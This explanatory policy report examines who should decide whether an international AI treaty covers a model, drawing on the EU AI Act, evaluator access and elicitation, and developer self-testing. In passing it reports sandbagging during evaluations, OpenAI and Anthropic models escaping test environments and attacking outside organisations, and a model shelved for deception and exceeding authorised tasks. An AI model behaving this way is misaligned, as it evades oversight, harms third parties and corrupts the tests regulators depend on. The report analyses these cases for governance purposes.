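# Who decides whether an AI model falls under a treaty: developers, national institutes, rival states or an international body

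## What has to be decided before a treaty applies to an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. Several groups have proposed international treaties to limit the dangers of the most capable models. Before a treaty that binds only those models can apply to a particular model, someone must decide whether it is one of them, which is called the coverage decision. A model subject to the treaty's special duties is a covered model. The line between covered and uncovered models is the threshold, which can be a test result or an amount of computation used in training. A coverage decision can mistakenly leave out a model above the threshold (a missed model) or include one below it (a wrongly covered model).

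Four kinds of body could decide whether the treaty covers a model. The developer could test its own model and declare whether it is covered (self-certification). A national testing institute run by the government could decide, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rival states could agree to let each other test their models (reciprocal testing). Or the treaty could create an international testing body whose own staff run the tests.

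No treaty in force gives developers, national institutes, rival states or an international body the power to decide whether an AI model falls under it. The evidence on how each would behave comes from domestic law, arms control, tests that governments have run on foreign models, and draft treaties. Who decides matters most when the home state, where the developer has its headquarters, finds that a model falls outside the treaty and an objecting state disputes that finding.

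### Coverage and compliance

AI treaties need one check to establish whether a rule applies to a model and another to establish whether the rule has been followed. A road law that sets a lower speed limit for lorries above a certain weight needs the same two checks. A weighbridge shows whether the limit applies to a particular lorry, and a speed camera shows whether the driver kept to it. Most of the technical work for AI treaties so far has gone into the second kind of check.

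*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an international AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them and settle disputes, and the technical means of checking that states comply. It sorts the technical measures in eight existing proposals, including inspectors in data centres, tamper-proof cameras, registers of chip locations and satellite surveillance. These are mostly ways to find computing hardware and see what its owners do with it. The paper takes the threshold as given, wherever the parties set it, and does not cover institutions or sovereignty.

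Checking whether a treaty covers a model overlaps with checking compliance when the threshold is an amount of computation. Inspectors who monitor a data centre for forbidden training runs also collect the figures that show how large a permitted run was. If the threshold is an ability, monitoring the chips is not enough, and someone has to test what the model can do. A mistake about which models are covered also undermines later inspections, because a state could pass every inspection of its covered models while an equally capable model that was missed remained subject to no obligations.

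### Five powers inside one decision

The authority to decide whether a treaty applies to an AI model consists of five powers, which different bodies can hold. A hypothetical treaty might cover any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

- Setting the threshold. Negotiators agree on that phrase, and somebody needs the authority to revise it as models change.
- Choosing the test. Somebody turns the phrase into tasks: which simulated network, how many attempts, what rate of success counts as "able".
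- Running the test. Somebody gets access to the model, operates it, and decides how much time and money to spend.
- Declaring the result. Somebody issues the finding that has legal effect.
- Reviewing the result. Somebody hears objections and can order a new test or set the finding aside.

A single organisation can hold most of these powers. OpenAI, the American developer of the GPT models, defined the levels of dangerous ability in its own voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. In a November 2026 release post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, by its own assessment (quoted in ptd (2026), *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, a collection of quotations on the forum LessWrong). A treaty could divide the same powers among several bodies, with states setting the threshold, a technical body choosing the test,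 a national institute running it and a tribunal hearing appeals.

Whoever holds the power of review needs to know how the others used theirs, and published test reports have been poor at showing this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. It scored how fully the reports described the evaluations, not their quality. Most reports gave at least an outline of what the testers had examined and how. Only three gave any information on how the testers were chosen and paid. Thirteen left out what access the testers had to the model, and none described it fully. An objecting state that received such a report could not tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or a tester's limited access to it.

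### Thresholds of computation and thresholds of capability

A computation threshold counts the arithmetic operations that the developer's chips perform during training. The European Union's AI Act uses one, set at 10^25 operations, and so do some of the draft treaties. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the count as

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it up. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data comes to 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, just over the European line. The hardware offers a cross-check. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second between them and would need about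 35 days for the job.

Two inspectors with the same records should therefore reach nearly the same figure. They may disagree about what to include, such as the computation used to generate artificial training data, and they may suspect that the records have been falsified. But a treaty can fix the counting rules in advance, and inspectors don't have to judge the model's abilities, so they have little discretion.

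The drawback is that computation is only a proxy for what the treaty is meant to control. AISI has used it to choose which models to test because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025, acknowledges that this could miss other systems that pose risks. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the computation needed for a dangerous ability may also fall over time, in which case a threshold that covered every dangerous model in the year of signing would miss more of them each year after.

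A capability threshold is defined directly by what a model can do. AISI describes such thresholds as specific abilities that indicate potentially severe risk, that someone could test for, and that should trigger action. They are hard to apply because they are first written as descriptions in words. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement means that the model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an extra, highly capable engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. No test measures that directly, so somebody has to choose tasks that stand for it and decide what score amounts to a highly capable engineer.

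To narrow this discretion, AISI planned to start with the ways a model could lead to harm, attach a set of tests to each threshold, and define in advance which results would count as above it. Setting the cutoff early stops a tester from moving it after seeing the scores, but the tester still has to decide which tasks to include and how much effort to put into testing. The choice of tasks matters because AISI had already found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another. A tester who picked the wrong area would get a low score from a model that was dangerous in another.

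### Access and elicitation

With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the tester also gets the weights and can retrain the model or study its internal activity while it runs. A developer might also grant something in between, such as a version without safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests) or permission to retrain the model on the developer's own machines.

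States disagree mainly over access to a model's weights, because whoever holds them can copy the model and run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a foreign government already has white-box access to it. To get the same access to a closed model, it needs the developer's cooperation and very likely the consent of the developer's home state, and neither has much reason to give a rival the weights.

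Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and testers' access to the model limits how much of it they can do. The main methods AISI lists are writing better prompts, adjusting the settings that govern the model's output, training it further on the kind of task in question, breaking its safeguards, and building software around it that lets it search the internet or manage files. AISI wrote that even with all of these, it had a long way to go before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a determined user could. Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high if testers tune the model on the same tasks they later use to grade it. The standard remedy is to keep the two sets of tasks separate.

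The time allowed for testing also matters. AISI described a quick automated round that takes a few days and gives low confidence that testers have seen the most the model can do, and an intensive round with human experts that can last several weeks. It did not say how often the quick round clears a model that the intensive round would have caught. A treaty with a short deadline for coverage decisions would in effect require the quick round.

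Coverage decisions also go out of date. AISI recommended retesting a model when its developer adds tools or retrains it for a special field, and when outsiders find better ways to draw out its abilities. That last case is awkward for a treaty because a model could cross the threshold without any change to its weights or any action by its developer. AISI thought the science was too young for a test to certify that a system is safe. Deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold is less demanding, but it relies on the same measurements.

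### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize runs it to compare AI models with one another and with people, who can solve all of the games. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but if a treaty covered every model that scored 80% or more on it, GPT-6.2 Astra would be covered only if the adapted setup were used.

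The difference comes from what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups using results for an earlier model, which scored 62.7% and 99.9% on them. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it has written for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

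Smaller choices also affect the result. OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with that setting at low, 38.6% at medium and 54.8% at high, so it would have exceeded a 50% threshold only at high. On the adapted setup, it scored above 96% at every level.

ARC Prize treats the two setups as measuring different things and now publishes scores from both. The standard setup compares all developers' models under identical conditions, and the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a treaty about danger, the higher score seems the better guide, since a customer who wanted to misuse the model could switch those features on. A state whose developers had built no such features might still object that its rivals' models were tested under different conditions. If it wanted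 its own models left uncovered, it might instead accept their lower scores without objecting. Unless the treaty specifies which setup to use, whoever chooses the test will decide.

A developer and a tester have already disagreed about which setup to use. In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context had tripled its score. The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out developer-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI had a commercial reason to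 argue for the setup that made its model look stronger. If a treaty put burdensome duties on covered models, a developer would have reason to argue for the setup that produced the lower score.

Whoever declares a result has some discretion over how to present it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%, while ARC Prize's analysis opened with the 62.7% and reported both. ARC Prize's summary list, *Results*, gives only 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and does not label the setup. All of these numbers are accurate, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge how firm it was.

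A model can also score below its ability because it holds back during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz warned users of GPT-6.2 Astra to watch for it, and AISI had raised the possibility that someone might manipulate a system so that it fails particular tasks. A high score is good evidence of an ability if the testers kept their tasks secret, but a low score is less conclusive because weak elicitation or sandbagging could also produce it. Proving that a model falls outside a treaty, as its home state may want to do, is therefore harder than proving that it falls inside.

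## The European Union: developers report their own models and the Commission can overrule them

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed legal procedure for deciding which models are covered. Because the Act is EU law and not a treaty between rivals, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can apply it directly to companies. The Act's covered models are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many different tasks and are capable enough, or widely enough used, to cause harm on a large scale. The Act puts its heaviest duties on their developers, who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

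The developer counts the computation that went into its model and makes the first decision about whether the model is covered. The Commission can reject a developer's claim that a model should be excluded, or designate a model that the developer never reported.

### The presumption above 10^25 operations

Article 51 covers a model if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The explanatory recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 51*, define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the leading models improve.

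Testing every model against that standard would be slow, so the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission needs only the operation count to rely on this presumption. Under the recitals, the total includes initial training, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, which settles one likely dispute about counting.

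Larch, a hypothetical model, has 150 billion weights and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its main training run takes 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 9.0 × 10^24, operations. Fine-tuning and artificial data add 0.6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10^24, 4% below the 10^25 threshold. Larch matches the best models on the market on published tests of programming and hacking.

The presumption doesn't apply to Larch, but Larch may still be a covered model because of what it can do. Even so, its developer doesn't have to report it. The Commission can adopt benchmarks to supplement the computation count. Until it does, its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list only two triggers for a report: passing 10^25 operations, or making a large enough modification to a model that is already covered.

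### Notice within two weeks

*Article 52*, the European Commission's official text of the procedure, requires a developer whose model passes the threshold to tell the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so they can usually predict how much computing the run will use. Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, gives this as the reason for asking for notice before training ends. The guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main run starts, so the Commission may hear of a model months before anyone can test it.

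The notice must include the estimated computation to two significant figures and the method used to estimate it. At this step the developer has to supply the evidence that brings its own model under the Act. If it doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company, and the duties apply from the day the model met the condition.

Larch's developer also has to keep counting training computation after release, because the guidelines treat everything it does to the model after the main run as part of the same model. Another 0.5 × 10^24 operations of training would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission once it knew this would happen. A company that retrains another developer's model generally becomes responsible for the new version if it uses more than a third of the original computation.

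### Arguing that a model should not count

When a developer notifies the Commission that its model meets the condition, it can also argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. Under Article 52, the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model then remains covered.

Under the guidelines, a developer contesting the presumption should provide actual or forecast test results. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of weights, the training data and the tools the model is expected to use. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the computation threshold. If extra training took Larch to 1.01 × 10^25, its developer could point out that it was only 1% over, but the argument would fail because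 of Larch's test scores. The developer of an inefficient model that used a lot of computation and performed poorly would have a better case.

A developer cannot get its model excluded by adding safeguards. If it trains the model to refuse every request for help with hacking, the Commission treats this as a way to manage the risk of a covered model. The Commission can therefore decide whether a model is covered without judging whether the developer is complying.

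Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision. Filing arguments does not suspend the developer's duties, so the developer gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a developer with a good case could remain bound by them for a long time. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

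The developer chooses which test results to submit, so if its model got two very different scores, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, it could submit only the lower one. The Commission can ask for more information or test the model itself, but it would first have to suspect that the submitted score was too low.

### Designation without the developer's agreement

Suppose instead that Larch stays at 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission then has to designate Larch to cover it, and the burden of proof moves to the Commission. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

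The Commission bases the decision on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The recitals in Mishcon de Reya's copy give examples: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and private users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. They call for an overall assessment but set no weights or thresholds for the criteria, so two officials could look at the same evidence on Larch and disagree.

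The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that the model meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to support it, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Larch's published test scores would support an alert on the second ground.

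Article 52's paragraph on designation is untidily drafted, as it refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. This probably matters little, because the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative and could use the panel's evidence to do so. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes the alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that should perhaps be covered, alongside the Office's own monitoring.

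If the Commission designates Larch on these criteria, the developer's duties start when the Commission informs it. The duties would be backdated only if the developer had passed the computation threshold without notifying the Commission.

### What the Commission can see when it tests a model

The Commission may need better evidence about Larch than its developer's published scores. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can do this to check whether a developer is complying, if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from models classified as having them.

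Read literally, the second purpose applies only to models that are already covered, and Larch is not. The Commission could try to invoke the first purpose by arguing that it needs to check the developer's computation count. An alert from the panel would give it a clearer route, because Article 90 then lets it use its investigative powers to assess the matter, including whether the model meets the conditions in Article 51. A treaty could avoid this problem by stating that the tester may demand access to decide whether a model is covered, before anyone has classified it.

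In July 2026 the Commission set out, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access it can demand once the power applies. It can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for permission to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. The access can match everything that the developer's own employees have. This white-box access would allow testers to use all the elicitation methods that AISI lists.

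Several provisions deal with ways a developer could weaken a test without openly refusing it. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds so that a slow service does not limit the number of attempts. It can also order the developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions. Developers can be fined for blocking an evaluation, even if they have committed no other offence, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

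The regulation leaves the AI Office to decide how much time or money testers should spend on elicitation and which setup they should use.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had contracts during at least the previous 12 months. The developer can challenge an expert's independence but cannot veto the appointment. Christoph warns in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models, and the conflict-of-interest check will reduce the number further.

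### Reassessment, the public list and the courts

Six months after designation, Larch's developer can ask the Commission to reassess the model. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the developer might argue that Larch no longer matches newer models. The Commission "may" reassess but does not have to. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

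Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of covered models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would let customers and other governments see which models the Commission had covered and notice if a model like Larch was missing.

The developer can also challenge the designation in court. Under general EU law, a company has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, and it can later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The developer has to show that the Commission broke the law or made a clear error. EU judges usually defer in part to the Commission on complex technical assessments, so the developer would struggle to win a dispute over how to weigh Larch's test scores. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The implementing regulation also pauses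 the five-year time limit for fines while a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice, so a developer can't avoid a fine by litigating until the limit expires.

### Practice so far

Developers have had to notify the Commission of covered models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The office still prefers to start with dialogue and intends to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. The document does not give the number of notifications.

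The Commission appears not to have published the list of covered models or announced any designation by early December 2026. Unofficial websites that name particular models as designated are not reliable evidence of a designation. So the part of the procedure that matters most for Larch seems untried. The scientific panel is also new. It first met shortly before the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* at the end of July 2026.

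Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on developers' cooperation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that one of its officials had complained that the larger companies were hesitant to share information. According to The Next Web, the EU also spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June. Since August, developers have had to give such access on request.

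The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 employees at the end of July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly different count of 36 for the evaluation unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The organisation Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

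The workload depends on the threshold, which dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. If that meant 30 models, the AI safety team would have little more than one person for each. AISI's intensive tests can take human experts several weeks, so the AI Office could not run such tests on all of those models at once. It would have to rely on developers' own results for most of them.

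The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, but Bertuzzi reported that in April it had not committed to doing so. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A higher threshold would free staff to examine the strongest models, but it would also leave more models in Larch's position, where the Commission has to make the case for covering them. Clearer designation criteria would help with those models, but an internal Commission note gave the criteria low priority for 2026 while keeping the threshold review among the year's main tasks, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

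### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The first known use of the new powers against leading developers concerns accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

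The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026, summarising Euronews). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests and was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

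These cases are mainly about compliance, but they also raise the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The guidelines support a broad reading in one respect, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. A treaty would need to say in its text whether it covers models before release, because a model can do damage during that period.

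### What a treaty could use

The order of these steps would work well in a treaty. A computation count gives developers a clear duty to report early, and the power to designate covers models like Larch that are more capable than expected for their computation. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on a developer whose model is above the threshold, because the developer has the weights, the training records and the staff to test it. Keeping the duties in force during a dispute would matter even more under a treaty, because disputes between states can last for years.

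The Commission's authority would be much harder to reproduce. Its rulings bind companies directly, it can fine them up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or restrict their sales, and the EU courts can settle disputes. An international body would have none of these powers unless states granted them. Giving testers employee-level access would also be harder to accept if they answered to a rival government. Even the Commission faces political pressure from abroad. After it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a separate law, US President Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported.

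The EU's power over foreign developers also depends on its market. An American or Chinese company has to follow the Act if it offers a model in the EU. The Commission would have nothing to restrict if a state built a powerful model for its armed forces and never offered it there. A treaty aimed at the most dangerous models would have to cover such models too, which would require the home state's consent.

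Article 52 also protects better against wrongly including a model than against missing one. A developer that thinks the Commission has wrongly included its model can present arguments, ask for reassessment and go to court. If the Commission misses a model, the scientific panel can send an alert, but the article gives other governments no right to demand a decision. In a treaty, an objecting state would need that right, a deadline for the decision and access to enough of the evidence to contest it.

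## Company self-testing and outside evaluators chosen by the company

The EU lets developers decide first whether its rules cover a model, but it can overrule them. A treaty could instead make the developer's decision final. Many states would find this self-certification the easiest arrangement to accept, because it requires no new institution and no foreign access to their companies' models. Some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices, which could make the companies' findings more credible without involving a government.

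### What a developer can do that outsiders cannot

A developer already has what a tester needs, including the engineers who built the model and the computers to run it. Its staff can start testing during training, months before an outsider would normally see the model. The weights also stay with the developer, which matters in a treaty between rivals.

OpenAI faced something close to a coverage decision in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. It wanted to know whether someone who downloaded the model could retrain it to reach the "High" level of biological or hacking ability in the company's safety policy. To find out, OpenAI's staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for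 such experiments. OpenAI asked outside experts to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results instead of repeating the work. It changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. A government institute with a small computing budget would have had to make a weaker attempt to draw out the model's abilities, and might have missed one that OpenAI's staff could find.

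Developers also sometimes act on test results even when doing so costs them money. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

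The decision shows that a company's own tests can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence of how a company would decide whether a treaty covers its model. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A coverage decision, by contrast, could put lasting duties on a model that customers were happy with. Outsiders also can't tell how many other models narrowly passed, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and chose what to publish.

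### Why a developer might leave its own model out

Being covered costs a developer money, since it may have to delay a release, tighten its security or admit inspectors. Let C be that cost, F the penalty for wrongly declaring a model uncovered, and p the chance that someone discovers the error and proves it. On money alone, a false declaration pays whenever

C > p × F

A developer with annual turnover of $20 billion would face a maximum fine of $600 million at the EU's rate of 3%. If being covered by the treaty would cost it $200 million, a false declaration pays unless the chance of discovery and proof is above one in three. Many companies would stay honest anyway, out of principle or for fear of a leak. But the chance of discovery and proof is probably low, because a developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by making little effort to elicit the model's full capabilities.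 An inspector who later got a higher score would struggle to prove that the developer had been dishonest.

A developer can also word an honest result so that it falls on the convenient side of a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version of the same report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

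No legal duty depended on the number. But if a treaty had covered any model able to double the speed of AI research, the public statement would have suggested that the model was clearly not covered, and the private one that it was a close call. A treaty should ask developers for their estimate, the range of uncertainty and the evidence, because a yes or no answer would not show how close the case was.

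### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve their own companies' designs on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House of Representatives' transport committee found in its final report (2020) that Boeing had played down the software's novelty. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, and they preferred to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid the training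 because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions.

Deciding whether MCAS counted as new resembles a coverage decision more closely than the rest of the certification does, because the answer affected how much scrutiny the system would get. Boeing, which would bear the cost of that scrutiny, supplied the description of the system.

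Boeing also had test results that the FAA lacked. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the committee, several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with this authority said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

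The FAA's own checks weakened as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they had not known about it. A review panel that included nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

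Other countries had largely accepted the FAA's certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within about a day, and much of the world followed before the United States did. An AI treaty that relied on developers' own tests could lose other states' confidence just as quickly, and those states would have no independent test results to use instead.

Congress kept delegation, but the law it passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act for it and prohibited companies from interfering with them. Boeing's engineers still knew the aircraft best, and the FAA could not have replaced them all. Even the system that failed had a regulator with the legal power to take back delegated work, and self-certification under a treaty might not have one.

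### Evaluators inside the companies' offices

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered a partial remedy. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

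OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in detail and notes that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

The terms leave the companies with most of the control:

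| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI agreed to the pilot and must approve each Transluce employee |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who decides on access | Anthropic could decline individual requests | OpenAI decides on requests for more; Transluce will publish what it asked for and the answers |
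| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Who could end it | Anthropic, which offered the access voluntarily | The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI must agree the terms of any longer one |

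OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no outside authority can overrule the company.

The fullest test of such an arrangement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, which was more access than METR had expected. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024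 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, say that the redactions mattered and list much of what was missing, but readers could not check its reasoning. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this drawback while defending the redactions. An objecting state, like any other reader, would have to trust an evaluator that the developer had chosen.

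METR neither asked for nor received permission to run the unreleased models for this assessment. It worked from records and interviews, so its unusually deep access still did not produce an independent test score. METR did learn the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, and a treaty could require a coverage decision by that date instead of waiting for a public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

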